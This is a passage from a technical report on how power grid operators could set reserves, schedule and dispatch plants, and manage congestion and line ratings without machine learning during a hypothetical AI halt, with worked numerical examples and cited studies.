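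Elsewhere, recent estimates are much smaller. *Uncertainty and Market Simulation Based Cost-Benefit Study for Dynamic Ramp Reserve Requirement* (Huang, Ross and colleagues, 2026) simulates MISO's ramp reserve, which covers changes in net load over the next ten minutes. Replacing MISO's fixed margin for uncertainty with one that varied by hour and season, and rose when uncertainty was high, would save about $510,000 a year. In the most common kind of high-uncertainty hour, the size of the requirement made no difference because the grid already had enough flexible capacity. The new margin was calculated from percentiles of past errors, so MISO could keep most of this saving without a trained model.

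### Reserve levels set by machine learning

An AI halt could also remove the program that sets how much reserve to hold. Britain and MISO have built trained models to do this, and California uses a regression.

Britain has traditionally set reserves using tables. Twice a year, staff use three years of past data to set levels for the coming season. According to *ESO Reserve Reform* (2024) by National Grid ESO (now NESO), the levels in the main table vary only by time of day and between weekdays and weekends, with a separate allowance for wind.

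The newer method, Dynamic Reserve Setting, uses tree ensembles that take in the wind forecast, temperature, time of day and other conditions. Evans, Kalair and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Reserve Setting*, trained 24 of these models, one for each number of hours ahead. Each recommends enough reserve to cover all but one in 365 half-hour periods. In a comparison with the old method on past data, four hours ahead, the results were:

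| | Old method | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Periods with too little reserve | 2.66% | 0.43% |
| Average shortfall in those periods | 774 MW | 397 MW |
| Largest shortfall | 4,406 MW | 1,490 MW |

The comparison probably overstates the trained model's advantage. The two methods used different definitions of error, and the model was trained on days scattered through the same years as the test days. The results also leave out how much reserve the old method held, and any method can reduce shortfalls by holding more. The developer has since estimated, in Smith Institute's *National Energy System Operator*, that the model could save more than 300 megawatts of reserve in each half hour. Going back to the tables might therefore mean buying about 300 megawatts more reserve and still having more shortfalls.

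Forecasts made further ahead are less accurate, so operators relying on them need more reserve. In the same tests, the recommended reserve averaged 3,958 megawatts four hours ahead and 5,146 megawatts a day ahead, an increase of 30 per cent.

A fixed table is weakest on unusual days. In one of National Grid ESO's examples, the model added about 700 megawatts to its baseline around midday on a stormy day. Engineers who went back to tables could add a storm allowance by hand, based on the size of past errors in similar weather. In a project that ended in January 2026, NESO developed models that set reserve separately for each region, according to its *Regional Reserve (DRS)*. These models would be harder to replace because a national table does not show where reserve is needed.

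The best evidence that a simple method can be enough comes from California. Until February 2023, CAISO sized its ramping reserve from the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of forecast errors in the same hour on the previous 40 weekdays or 20 weekend days. It then switched to quantile regression, which estimates the level that errors should exceed only, for example, 2.5 per cent of the time under given conditions. CAISO's version fits short formulas to the demand, wind and solar forecasts. These formulas are simple enough to count as a conventional method, so CAISO could keep using them through most halts.

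In CAISO's own tests, the regression covered errors about as well as the percentiles did and required less reserve on average (Zhou, 2022, *Flexible Ramping Uncertainty Calculation in the Western Energy Imbalance Market (WEIM)*). CAISO's market monitor later found a mistake in the data behind the choice of model. Jeong (2023) reproduced the method for the monitor in *Review of mosaic quantile regression for estimating net load uncertainty* and found little difference in practice, with the percentiles slightly more reliable and the regression requiring slightly less reserve. In one of the main tests, only 35 per cent of the regression's coefficients were statistically distinguishable from zero. The regression also had effectively only about 13 extreme errors to learn from for weekdays and five for weekends. Jeong recommended that CAISO consider returning to percentiles while it developed a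 better method. CAISO has kept the regression and uses the same two-stage approach for its new day-ahead reserve, according to its *Imbalance Reserve Requirements Data on OASIS* (2025).

MISO relies more on machine learning. A trained model predicts whether the next day's uncertainty will be low, medium or high, and MISO sets its short-term reserve to match. This reserve covers errors from 30 minutes to three hours ahead. *Dynamic Reserve* (Ghesmati, Tsai and Wang, 2026) reports that MISO is extending the approach to regulation and ramp reserve. The model runs in Microsoft's commercial cloud, so even an order closing only commercial data centres could stop it. Staff could then choose the risk level from the weather forecast and look up the reserve in a table. They already use their own judgement in bad weather. During Winter Storm Heather, the model predicted a high risk, and staff increased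 the reserve further because the cold resembled two earlier disasters.

If an operator's past forecasts came from trained models, percentiles of their errors would be too low for the fallback forecast, especially in the first weeks of a halt. The old errors would take eight weeks to drop out of a 40-weekday window. Operators can avoid this by running the fallback forecast on past dates and storing its errors before a halt. Without that record, they could scale up the old percentiles. If fallback errors are typically 1.5 times as large, they would hold 1.5 times the margin and adjust it as new errors came in.

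### When extra reserve is not for sale

The costs above assume that spare capacity is available to buy. Suppose a region's plants and batteries can supply 56,000 megawatts and its largest plant produces 1,400. With the illustrative forecast errors, the operator needs about 4,000 megawatts of reserve with trained models and 5,530 with fallback forecasts, including enough to cover the loss of the largest plant. If forecast net load is 48,000 megawatts, the region has 8,000 to spare, and switching to the fallback only makes electricity more expensive. If net load is 51,000, only 5,000 megawatts are left. That is enough with trained models but 530 too little with the fallback, and a higher price would not add capacity that day.

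A reserve shortage causes an outage only if something then goes wrong. If the largest plant fails on a tight day, 3,600 megawatts remain to cover forecast errors. If errors follow a bell curve, they would exceed this in about one hour in 1,600 with trained models and one in 50 with the fallback. The fallback's errors are about 60 per cent larger, but they make a shortage about 30 times as likely. The cost of reserves is therefore a poor guide to reliability, because it grows roughly in line with errors while the risk on a tight day grows much faster.

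The steep curve also means that a small increase in reserves can reduce risk considerably. In scenarios for Texas published by S&P Global, cutting the yearly chance of outages from 10 to 5 per cent required raising reserves only from 3,566 to 3,927 megawatts.

Texas unintentionally tested running its grid with less reserve in 2026, when the mistakes in ERCOT's program led it to buy about 3,700 megawatts less than its rules required for more than half of the year. McDonald and Reimers (2026), in *IMM Commentary on the 2027 AS Methodology*, point out that reserves never fell below 4,000 megawatts, despite a severe winter storm and a summer peak about 6,000 megawatts above the previous record. They conclude that ERCOT's model greatly overstates the risk. ERCOT agrees that it had no reliability problems but attributes this to spare capacity, new batteries and cheap non-spinning reserve, of which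 it often bought more than planned. It kept the lower requirement for the rest of the year, though its *2026 Minimum Monthly Ancillary Service Requirements Update* (2026) added some reserve in a limited number of hours, mostly overnight.

The result is encouraging, but forecasts in Texas did not get worse during those months. Halting machine learning would use up actual reserve capacity as well as change the reserve requirement. Figures in *Overview of 2025 State of the Market Report for ERCOT* (McDonald, 2026) show when this would matter. Reserves available for immediate use averaged more than 11,000 megawatts in 2025 and fell below 6,500 in only 106 hours. An unexpected error of 3,700 megawatts would be harmless in an average hour, but in those 106 hours it could leave less than 2,800. Texas reserves have not fallen that low since 2023. Between 2016 and 2022, when reserves averaged about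 5,000 megawatts, the same error in an average hour would have left 1,300, which is below the 1,500 that the market monitor uses as the threshold for cutting off customers.

Much of the new reserve comes from batteries, which can run out. McDonald calls errors in forecasting how much charge batteries hold a growing challenge. In a halt, ERCOT would lose its trained models for that forecast, and operators would need frequent charge readings from battery owners to know how long the reserve could last.

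When reserves run low, the Texas grid operator issues a Watch, which is a warning, and then moves through the stages of an energy emergency. Operators can ask customers to use less, pay large ones to switch off and seek emergency imports. If that is not enough, they order rotating outages, in which utilities cut power to one area after another to keep the whole grid from collapsing. Texas can import little because it has limited links to other grids. Better-connected regions can normally get more help from their neighbours, but in a general AI halt those neighbours would also be using worse forecasts and holding back more reserve. A storm can also strain many regions at once, as Winter Storm Elliott did in December 2022, when many US operators declared energy emergencies. Capacity that AI data centres stopped using would help, but operators should first check that it is where they need it.

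Operators can also keep costs down by accepting more risk of a warning. For 2026, ERCOT proposed 8,300 megawatts of the two slower reserves, while its independent market monitor argued for about 3,600 in *Comments on ERCOT's 2026 AS Methodology* (2025). ERCOT wanted to avoid even a warning, called a Watch, and allowed for forecast errors six hours ahead, while the monitor wanted to avoid outages and allowed for errors one hour ahead. Mago warns that a shorter horizon would probably force ERCOT to order more plants to start at short notice. Saving money this way would be risky during a halt, because operators would have less warning of a shortage and slow plants might not have time to start.

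## Scheduling and dispatching power plants without machine learning

An operator can use a net load forecast and a reserve target to decide which plants to start and how much each should produce. Most operators do this with optimisation solvers, which aren't trained on data and so would keep running during an AI halt. Researchers have mainly used machine learning to speed up the solvers or approximate their solutions.

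### Dispatching three plants by hand

Suppose demand is 300 megawatts and three plants are running:

| Plant | Capacity | Offer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 200 MW | $20 per MWh |
| B | 150 MW | $35 per MWh |
| C | 100 MW | $80 per MWh |

The cheapest plan uses the plants in order of price, which engineers call merit order. A produces its full 200 megawatts, B produces the other 100, and C produces nothing. The cost is 200 × 20 + 100 × 35, or $7,500 an hour. If demand rose by one megawatt, B would supply it, so in many markets every producing plant is paid B's price of $35.

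A real grid has too many plants and limits to do this by eye. The general problem is

$$\min_{p}\ \sum_i c_i\,p_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i p_i = D,\qquad P^{min}_i \le p_i \le P^{max}_i,\qquad |f_\ell(p)| \le F_\ell$$

where $p_i$ is the output of plant $i$, $c_i$ is its price, $D$ is demand, and $P^{min}_i$ and $P^{max}_i$ are the plant's lowest and highest output. $f_\ell(p)$ is the flow on line $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ is the line's limit. Operators add constraints for reserve and for how fast each plant can change its output.

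Dispatch software approximates line flows as weighted sums of plant output and demand. Every cost and limit is then a sum of outputs multiplied by fixed numbers, which makes the problem a linear program. The plans that meet all the limits form a shape with flat faces, and at least one of its corners is a cheapest plan. The simplex method, which George Dantzig devised in 1947, moves from corner to corner as long as the cost falls. In the example, it might start with A at 200 megawatts and C at 100, which costs $12,000 an hour. Replacing C with B lowers the cost to $7,500. Any further change would replace cheaper power with more expensive power, so the method stops.

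### Why it is harder to decide which plants to start

Unit commitment adds a variable $u_{i,t}$ for each plant and hour, which is 1 if the plant is on and 0 if it is off. Pramita and O'Sullivan (2026), in *Reinforcement learning on the EPRI AI-ccelerating Unit Commitment benchmark*, set out the problem for 51 plants over 72 hours. Without a small term for surplus power, they minimise

$$\sum_{t}\Bigl[\sum_i \bigl(C_i(p_{i,t}) + S_i\,s_{i,t}\bigr) + \lambda E_t\Bigr]$$

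$C_i$ is the plant's running cost and $S_i$ is the cost of starting it. $s_{i,t}$ is 1 in an hour when the plant starts, and $E_t$ is demand that nobody supplies, with a penalty $\lambda$ of $12,533 per megawatt-hour. The limits on output become

$$P^{min}_i u_{i,t} \le p_{i,t} \le P^{max}_i u_{i,t}$$

so a plant that is off produces nothing, and a plant that is on must produce at least its minimum. Other constraints set how long a plant must stay on or off once it has switched.

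The minimum output can make merit order wrong. Suppose demand falls to 210 megawatts and B cannot run below 120, while A and C have no minimum. Under merit order, A and B would run. B would have to produce 120 megawatts and A would drop to 90, which would cost $6,000 an hour. Leaving B off and taking 10 megawatts from the expensive plant C would cost $4,800 an hour.

Solvers handle on-off variables with mixed-integer linear programming, usually by a method called branch and bound. The solver first lets plants be partly on. If B were a twelfth on, it could produce 10 megawatts and the plan would cost $4,350. That is physically impossible, but it proves that no real plan can cost less. The solver then tries B off, for $4,800, and B on, for $6,000, and keeps the cheaper plan. In a large problem, it can reject a whole group of plans if the lowest possible cost for the group is higher than the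 cost of a plan it already has. It stops when the cost of its best plan is within a set margin of the proven minimum, typically a fraction of one per cent.

Even so, the number of combinations can be a problem. Scheduling Pramita and O'Sullivan's 51 plants over 72 hours takes 3,672 on-off decisions. The full version of their test system also has hydro plants and batteries. In *Learning to Fix*, Fritz, Makrides and colleagues (2026) solved it with a commercial solver in about a minute on average, but the hardest case took nearly 16 minutes.

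US operators repeat the calculation many times a day. Slides published by the US energy regulator, FERC (2020), list one run for the day-ahead market, two for reliability and another 24 over the day. Plants and lines stay the same between runs and demand changes only slightly, but according to the slides, operators start each run from scratch and discard everything at the end. This wastes computing time, but it also means the standard method would lose no learned knowledge in a halt.

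Of the main inputs to scheduling, only the forecasts are likely to come from a trained model. *PowerMarketJax* (2026), a set of simulated electricity markets for research, describes the usual arrangement, in which plant owners submit price offers for the next day and the operator already has each plant's start-up cost, ramp rate and minimum running time on file.

### Giving the solver a learned guess

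A trained model can predict from tomorrow's demand which plants should be on. A program can use the prediction as a starting point that the solver can change, called a warm start, or it can fix some of the predicted decisions so that the solver has fewer to make. A bad prediction wastes time when used as a warm start, but it can make the schedule more expensive or impossible when its decisions are fixed.

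Fritz and colleagues won a 2025 competition organised by EPRI with a program that fixes most of the on-off decisions before the solver runs. The test system was a simplified Irish grid with 51 thermal plants and no line limits. The program finds the 50 past cases most similar to the new one. If a plant was on at a given hour in nearly all of them, the program fixes it as on for that hour. The required level of agreement differs by plant because some mistakes cost more than others. The solver then decides the remaining on-off variables, about a fifth of the total.

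This made the solver 20.8 times faster on average and cut the average solution time to under five seconds. The schedules cost an average of 0.48 per cent more than the proven minimum, compared with 0.19 per cent for the full solver, and the worst cost 6.6 per cent more. In one of 525 test cases, the fixed decisions left no workable schedule. The guess was much less useful without a solver, as only 58 of the 525 schedules worked when the program fixed every decision.

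*A Multi-Stage Warm-Start Deep Learning Framework for Unit Commitment* (2026) uses the safer approach on a version of the same grid. A neural network proposes a schedule, a set of rules repairs it, and the solver starts from the result. Pramita and O'Sullivan summarise what appears to be the same work. They report that only 31.6 per cent of the network's raw schedules were workable, but that all were workable after the repair and the solver, usually at almost the lowest possible cost. These tests assumed perfect forecasts and left out line limits, so they don't show how well learned guesses would work on a congested grid.

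This approach appears to have come closest to regular use at MISO. According to Argonne's *Artificial Intelligence for Improved Grid Operations and Planning*, researchers at the US national laboratory can now solve unit commitment about 12 times faster with a learned aid, and an early version was successful in tests at MISO. These were tests rather than production use, and the aid still needs the standard solver that it speeds up.

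An operator can get some of the benefit of a learned starting guess without machine learning. Pramita and O'Sullivan start their solver from a simple merit-order schedule. Another option is to reuse part of an earlier calculation, which *Warm-Startable Progressive Integrality Outer-Inner Approximation for AC Unit Commitment with Conic Formulation* (2026) tested on a 200-bus model of central Illinois. A bus is a point where lines, plants or customers connect. After demand changed, reusing information from the original solution worked much better than starting without it.

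### Dropping limits that will not matter

Most lines carry much less power than their limits allow at any given time. If a trained model can predict which limits will matter, the solver can ignore the rest. Suppose a grid has 3,000 line limits and the model keeps 200. The solver finds a plan using those 200, and a program then checks the plan against the other 2,800. If the plan breaks one of them, the program adds that limit and runs the solver again.

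*Large-scale Grid Optimization* (2025), a review of the field, also notes the advantage of being able to check the dropped limits afterwards. It describes using the same idea to skip equipment failures that would hardly affect the grid. One learned method did this orders of magnitude faster than conventional screening, but with mixed accuracy. If a failure is wrongly skipped and nobody checks it later, the plan could overload a line when that failure happens.

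The conventional substitute for machine learning starts with the limits that constrained yesterday's plan and adds any that the new plan breaks. This may take a few more rounds than the machine learning method, but the final plan meets the same limits.

### Approximating power flow

Linear dispatch leaves out the effects of voltage and reactive power on power flow in an alternating-current grid. Reactive power moves back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. AC optimal power flow includes these effects, but its equations are non-linear and much slower to solve. A neural network can learn to estimate the solution directly from demand.

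The table gives the main results of *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) and *A hard-constrained NN learning framework for rapidly restoring AC-OPF from DC-OPF* (Chen, Knueven and Jones, 2026).

| What the network predicts | Speed gain | Extra cost | Broken limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltages (*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*) | 6,780 to 60,397 times | Up to 4.2% | Minor on average, but supply and demand do not match exactly |
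| Plant output, followed by a physical power-flow calculation (same work) | 40 to 140 times | Up to 4.2% | Minor on average; all demand met |
| Corrections to a linear solution (Chen and colleagues) | 40 times | Under 1% | About 0.0001 on average, in scaled units |

The largest speed gain comes from skipping the physical calculation that keeps supply and demand in balance. An operator would probably accept the slower version that includes it. Chen and colleagues' neural network also works by correcting a linear solution, so an operator using it would still have to run a conventional solver.

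A neural network with good average results can still, in rare cases, give an answer that overloads a line. Engineers can try to prove that a network stays within limits for every input in a given range, but this is much harder for wider networks. *Rethinking Neural Width for Alternating Current Optimal Power Flow Proxies* (2026) therefore trains compact networks. With 25,000 training examples, their average extra cost was well below 0.5 per cent, and their voltage errors were about 0.01 per cent of normal voltage.

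ERCOT has only listed this as a potential use, so a halt would not change its real-time studies.

### Replacing the solver with reinforcement learning

A model trained by trial and error could in principle schedule plants without any solver. Pramita and O'Sullivan tested this on the 51-plant system. Models trained from scratch switched on about twice as many plants as necessary, and their schedules cost 39 to 64 per cent more than the solver's best schedule.

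The cause was largely the random experimentation in training. Each plant's on/off decision was drawn at random separately, so a plant that should have been on was sometimes off. If a schedule needs ten plants and each has a 2 per cent chance of switching off at random, at least one will be off 18 per cent of the time. Unmet demand carries a very large penalty, so the models learned to keep spare plants running, and they still did so after the experimentation ended.

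A simple merit-order rule did much better. Its schedules cost 1.6 to 7 per cent more than the best ones, or 10 to 24 per cent more after adding the penalty for unmet demand. The second range is higher because the rule sometimes left customers short of power. Keeping more plants in reserve should reduce these shortages, but at a higher running cost.

Training a model to copy the solver's schedules, then refining it through cautious trial and error, reduced the extra cost to 2.6 per cent, or about 5 per cent with penalties. The model was most useful as another aid to the solver. Holding its most confident decisions fixed made the solver 3.8 to 8.5 times faster and added an average of 0.10 to 0.25 per cent to the cost.

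### What a halt would take away

If the solver still runs, halting machine learning slows the calculations. At the average times that Fritz and colleagues measured, an operator with one computer and 20 minutes could study about 255 cases with the machine-learning aid and 20 without it. The main schedule would still be ready, but the operator would have tested it against fewer combinations of weather and plant failures. Running more computers in parallel could recover some of the loss.

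The grid operator could also stop the solver earlier. If generation costs $20 million a day, accepting a schedule within 1 per cent of the minimum cost instead of 0.25 per cent would cost up to $150,000 more a day, which is affordable for a few weeks.

Losing a learned aid matters more if the operator has come to depend on the extra speed. The operator might have added thousands of small batteries to the problem, or shortened the time between receiving offers and publishing the schedule. The unaided solver might then miss the deadline on a difficult day. An operator that adopts a learned aid should therefore keep an older, simpler version of the problem that the solver can finish on time without the aid, and record how long it takes on the hardest past days. It should also ask the solver's vendor whether the product contains a small trained component, for example to choose its settings, and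 how to turn it off.

If a learned model has replaced the solver, halting the model leaves the operator without its usual way to schedule and dispatch plants. To restore the solver, the operator would need a current model of the network, every plant's costs and limits, working software and people who can find mistakes in all of these. This could take months if nobody had maintained them. In the meantime, the operator would have to use something like the merit-order rule. Based on Pramita and O'Sullivan's figures, this would add $320,000 to $1.4 million a day to the same $20 million bill, not counting any shortages. The added cost would probably be higher on a congested grid, because their test had no line limits.

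Such a replacement seems unlikely at the large US operators. Pramita and O'Sullivan describe mixed-integer programming as the industry standard. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, PJM's chief strategy officer, Khan (2026), lists uses of AI such as planning outages, improving forecasts and checking how well plants follow dispatch instructions, but does not include deciding those instructions. "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid," Khan writes.

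It is less clear whether operators elsewhere schedule power plants without machine learning. Energinet, the Danish operator, has worked with IBM on a "virtual operator", according to *Large-scale Grid Optimization*. State Grid uses reinforcement learning for scheduling in China, but it is not established whether the model replaced a solver or only helps the people who use one. This is the most important case to check because State Grid's network is so large.

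The way machine learning models are trained makes it somewhat less likely that an operator would abandon its solver altogether. Fritz and colleagues' program learns from past schedules that a solver produced, and Pramita and O'Sullivan's best models copied such schedules. An operator using either method would need a solver to produce new examples whenever plants opened or closed. But it might run the solver offline only a few times a year, and would then have to reconnect it to live data before using it to schedule plants again.

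### When the dispatch software fails

Conventional dispatch software can also fail, and an order to stop using AI could shut it down if the order defined AI very broadly. Operators have procedures for working without the software for a short time.

The manual for ERCOT's real-time desk, in force since 1 September 2026, covers failures of the dispatch program. If the program has not produced a new solution for 425 seconds, about seven minutes, the control system automatically switches to emergency instructions. Staff try to run the program by hand and, if that fails, call technical support and use a telephone hotline to warn the companies that represent power plants and those that run the power lines. If the program is running but bad input makes its results wrong, staff switch to emergency instructions themselves. They might need to do this during an AI halt if a missing wind forecast reached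 the program as a row of zeros.

Emergency instructions start from the last valid ones. ERCOT's *Emergency Basepoints Calculation and Deployment* (2006), the original design paper, proposed that each plant hold its last target until an operator enters a total change in megawatts. The software divides an increase $\Delta$ among the running plants in proportion to their spare capacity:

$$\Delta p_i = \Delta\,\frac{P^{max}_i - p_i}{\sum_j (P^{max}_j - p_j)}$$

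In the three-plant example, A has no spare capacity, B has 50 megawatts and C has 100. If demand rises from 300 to 330 megawatts, B increases by 10 and C by 20, and the total cost becomes $9,450 an hour. The solver would have taken all 30 from B, which would have brought the total to $8,550 an hour. The formula keeps supply and demand in balance but doesn't account for price or line limits, so staff have to watch for overloads separately.

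Automatic generation control works separately from dispatch and corrects the small differences in the meantime. ERCOT's staff enter a change when the reserve for those corrections is no longer enough to hold frequency.

Operators can also dispatch a plant by telephone. The operator gives the plant's name, the output required, the start time and the duration. The person receiving the call repeats the message, and the operator confirms it. Choosing plants from a list ordered by price is cheaper than sharing out changes in proportion, since the operator in the example would call only B. The market manual of WESM, the Philippine wholesale electricity market, includes a detailed procedure for producing such a list, called a merit order table.

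Telephone dispatch is slow. If each call takes a minute, one person can change the output of five plants in a normal five-minute dispatch period. Texas has about 1,250 generating units, so operators would have to give most plants a fixed schedule for several hours and adjust only a few large, flexible ones. One call to a company with many plants could cover several units, but the company would then need its own way of dividing the change among them.

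Dispatch software usually calculates prices as well, so an operator may have to suspend the market when the software fails. Suspension changes how plants are paid but does not switch them off. In June 2022, AEMO suspended Australia's spot market for about nine days after fuel costs and price caps had led many owners to withdraw plants. It directed plants to run and kept the grid supplied. This is evidence that a grid can run for days without a normal market. The dispatch software had not failed, however, so the episode does not show whether a grid could run that long without it.

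Staff may have little experience of any of these procedures. In *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*, Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021) point out that some high-impact tasks are so rare that an operator could go a whole career without performing them, but must still be able to do so. They also list manual control after a malfunction among the things a control-room tool must allow.

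## Managing overloaded lines without machine learning

A dispatch plan can match supply to demand and still send too much power down one line. Power divides among the paths between plants and customers, with more flowing along the paths that resist it least, and operators can't simply assign it a route. Current heats a line, making it expand and sag towards the trees and ground below. Operators keep the flow under a limit that stops the line from sagging too far, and use contingency analysis to allow for failures elsewhere.

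In the three-plant example, the cheapest plan took 200 megawatts from plant A and 100 from plant B and cost $7,500 an hour. If the line from A can carry only 150 megawatts, A and B must each produce 150, and the cost rises to $8,250. Engineers call this congestion, and moving output from A to B to relieve it is redispatch. When operators tell a wind or solar farm to produce less, they call it curtailment.

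Congestion is expensive where wind farms are far from cities. EM-Power's *Optimizing Grid Operation* (2026), using figures from the research company Montel, reports that Scotland curtailed more than 10 terawatt-hours of wind power in 2025, largely because the lines to the south could not carry it. Wind farms received £343 million for producing less, and replacing their output cost more than £1 billion. Curtailment cost Germany €435 million in the same year.

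### Choosing which plants to move

In the example, every megawatt from A uses the congested line. On a real network, only part of a plant's output reaches any given line, and operators need to know how much. They use a sensitivity factor, the power transfer distribution factor, which is the change in a line's flow when a plant produces one more megawatt and a fixed reference point absorbs it. The effect of a redispatch on line $\ell$ is then

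$$\Delta f_\ell = \sum_i \Phi_{\ell,i}\,\Delta p_i$$

where $\Phi_{\ell,i}$ is the factor for plant $i$ and $\Delta p_i$ is the change in its output.

Suppose a line is 20 megawatts over its limit. An extra megawatt from generator A adds 0.6 megawatts to the line's flow, one from generator B adds 0.1, and one from generator C reduces it by 0.2. Moving a megawatt of output from A to B relieves the line by 0.5 megawatts, so the operator has to move 40. B's power costs $15 more per megawatt-hour than A's, so the change costs $600 an hour. Moving output from A to C relieves the line by 0.8 megawatts per megawatt, so the operator would have to move only 25, but C's power costs $60 more per megawatt-hour than A's. B is the better choice because using C would cost $1,500 an hour, even with fewer megawatts moved.

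A related factor covers failures. If line $e$ fails, the flow on line $\ell$ becomes

$$f_\ell^{(e)} = f_\ell + L_{\ell,e}\,f_e$$

where $L_{\ell,e}$ is the share of the failed line's flow that moves to line $\ell$. If the failed line was carrying 300 megawatts and the factor is 0.6, its neighbour gains 180.

Engineers calculate both factors from circuit laws and a map of the network, without training data. The factors are approximate, as linear dispatch is, so the operator should check the chosen plan with a full power-flow calculation. They also depend on which lines are in service, so software has to recalculate them after any switching. This method is already standard, and an AI halt would not affect it.

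### Limits that change with the weather

Machine learning has more influence on the line limits themselves. A line's limit depends on how quickly it loses heat. At its highest safe temperature, the heat it gains from current and sunshine must equal the heat it loses, which gives the largest safe current:

$$I = \sqrt{\frac{q_c + q_r - q_s}{R}}$$

Here $q_c$ is the heat that moving air carries away, $q_r$ is the heat the line radiates and $q_s$ is the heat it absorbs from the sun, all in watts per metre. $R$ is the line's resistance in ohms per metre. If the three heat terms are 80, 25 and 15 and the resistance is 0.00009, the limit is 1,000 amperes. If stronger wind raises $q_c$ to 120, the limit rises to about 1,200 amperes.

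Wind affects a line's capacity more than air temperature does. Singh, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Dynamic Line Rating for ACSR Conductors using IEEE-738*, applied a standard version of this formula to a common type of line in 832 combinations of weather and daylight. On a night at 15°C, going from still air to a wind of about 15 metres per second added 1,819 amperes of capacity. Cooling the air from 50°C to 15°C added 267 amperes in still air and 683 in the strongest wind. The gains from wind are upper limits, because Singh and colleagues assumed that it blew straight across the line.

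Operators traditionally use a fixed rating, which assumes a hot day with little wind. An ambient-adjusted rating uses the actual air temperature, and a dynamic line rating also accounts for wind and sunshine. *Dynamic Line Ratings Counteract Transmission Investment Needs Driven by Climate Change* (2026) explains that all three come from the same equation and differ only in their weather inputs.

An operator can calculate the present rating from measurements and the formula alone. Machine learning helps to forecast tomorrow's rating, which the operator needs for the day-ahead schedule. In the system described in *Development of Multivariate Attention LSTM Model For Dynamic Line Rating Forecasting* (2026), sensors on the line send readings to a server, the server applies the formula, and a neural network predicts the next ratings from the results. Without machine learning, this system would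 lose only the prediction step.

In *Probabilistic Dynamic Line Rating with Line Graph Convolutional LSTM*, Kim, Dvorkin and Kim (2025) estimated the value of better forecasts. They simulated a year on a synthetic Texas grid with 123 buses and an average demand of 38 gigawatts. The simulated operator scheduled plants a day ahead using forecasts of demand and line limits, then corrected the schedule in real time.

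| Limits used in the day-ahead schedule | Average total cost per hour | Real-time curtailment per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratings | $1,241,020 | 131.3 MWh |
| Neural network that studies each line separately | $1,231,830 | 124.4 MWh |
| Neural network that studies the whole grid, with a safety margin | $1,231,330 | 124.4 MWh |
| Perfect knowledge of the ratings | $1,231,000 | 124.3 MWh |

In Kim and colleagues' cost comparison, returning to fixed ratings would cost $9,690 an hour more than using the best forecast, which is 0.8 per cent of the total or about $1.6 million a week. The gap was about five times as large when they compared the most expensive tenth of hours. The two neural networks differed by only $500 an hour, even though the simpler one often set limits too high. Most of the saving therefore came from letting the limits vary with the weather at all. A physical weather forecast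 put through the heat formula would probably keep much of that saving, though the comparison did not include this method. Kim and colleagues also assumed that the operator would know each line's true limit in real time, so an operator without good sensors would need a larger safety margin.

The best fallback depends on what data the operator still receives:

| Data still available | Rating to use |
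|---|---|
| Line sensors or local weather readings | Heat formula, for the present limit |
| Physical weather forecast | Heat formula with a safety margin, for tomorrow's limit |
| Air temperature only | Ambient-adjusted rating |
| None | Fixed rating, lowered on hot, still days |

The last row needs the extra caution because fixed ratings aren't always safe. In Kim and colleagues' data, they were too high about 3 per cent of the time.

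In the three-plant example, suppose a cool wind raises the limit on A's line from 150 to 180 megawatts. A then produces 180 and B produces 120, at a cost of $7,800 an hour. Returning to the fixed limit would add $450 an hour. If the line is already carrying 180 megawatts when the halt begins, the operator should shift output from A to B before lowering the limit in the software. Otherwise the software will suddenly show an overload, even though the line is no hotter than before.

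### What operators have gained from dynamic ratings

Measured gains vary widely. National Grid, which owns the high-voltage lines in England and Wales, reports an average capacity increase of 8 per cent and savings of £21 million over five years. It is extending the technology to 39 circuits, covering more than 900 kilometres.

Great River Energy, a Minnesota utility, found much more spare capacity on one pilot line. The line's dynamic rating averaged 211 megavolt-amperes (roughly megawatts) in the summer of 2024, compared with a fixed rating of 142, according to T&D World's *One Year Later* (2025), written by an employee of the utility and one from its sensor supplier. However, another company's equipment on the same circuit limited the flow to 173, so the usable gain was 22 per cent instead of 49. The dynamic rating was slightly below the fixed one 2 to 3 per cent of the time, close to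 the figure in Kim and colleagues' simulation.

A small gain can be very valuable on the right line. PPL Electric, in Pennsylvania, saved about $64 million in congestion costs in one year from a single line, according to slides by its supplier, Ampacimon (2024). That is about $1.2 million a week, compared with roughly £80,000 a week for National Grid. PPL's staff also have a fallback, a table of ambient-adjusted ratings that they can compare with the sensor ratings, according to Ampacimon's *Success stories*.

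Sensors and a physical formula can produce these gains without machine learning, so the gains don't measure what machine learning adds. The best-known estimate of AI's potential in this area has the same problem. The IEA estimates that existing AI applications could unlock 175 gigawatts of transmission capacity if the electricity industry adopted them widely, but an article in RiEnergia, an Italian energy publication, attributes the gain to both remote sensors and AI-based management. The 175 gigawatts is therefore an upper estimate of what the industry could gain in future. If operators had to stop using machine learning, they would lose only the part of that capacity they were already using, minus whatever the sensors and formula could still provide.

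### Rerouting power by switching

Operators can also relieve a line without changing any plant's output, by changing how lines connect at a substation. This costs almost nothing compared with redispatch. Lines and plants connect at substations to thick conductors called busbars. If a substation has two busbars, operators can separate them and choose which lines connect to each. Power can then no longer pass freely between the two groups of lines, so some of it takes another route through the grid.

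The difficulty is the number of choices. A substation with ten connections has 512 ways to divide them between two busbars, counting mirror images as one. Two such substations have 262,144 combinations, and the chosen one has to work as flows change through the day. NESO's *Network Topology Optimisation*, a review of software for this problem, notes that finding the best actions by hand gets harder when staff combine two or three of them.

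The French grid operator RTE's Learning to Run a Power Network competitions test automatic methods on this problem. In the 2026 edition, a program runs a simulated network with 118 buses, 186 lines and 62 generators for a week, in five-minute steps. It needs no human approval to switch lines, divide substations, redispatch plants, curtail renewables or use storage. Simulated attacks disconnect lines without warning, and any line overloaded for more than three steps in a row trips.

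Reinforcement learning has won at least one earlier competition, but one of the five top-ranked entries in 2026 made its decisions without a trained model. Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026), in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, describe how it works:

1. The program collects possible actions from a library of 907 substation arrangements, from sensitivity factors and from an optimisation solver.
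2. It simulates the grid for the next ten minutes after each action.
3. It chooses the action, or combination of actions, that best relieves the lines without too much curtailment or redispatch.

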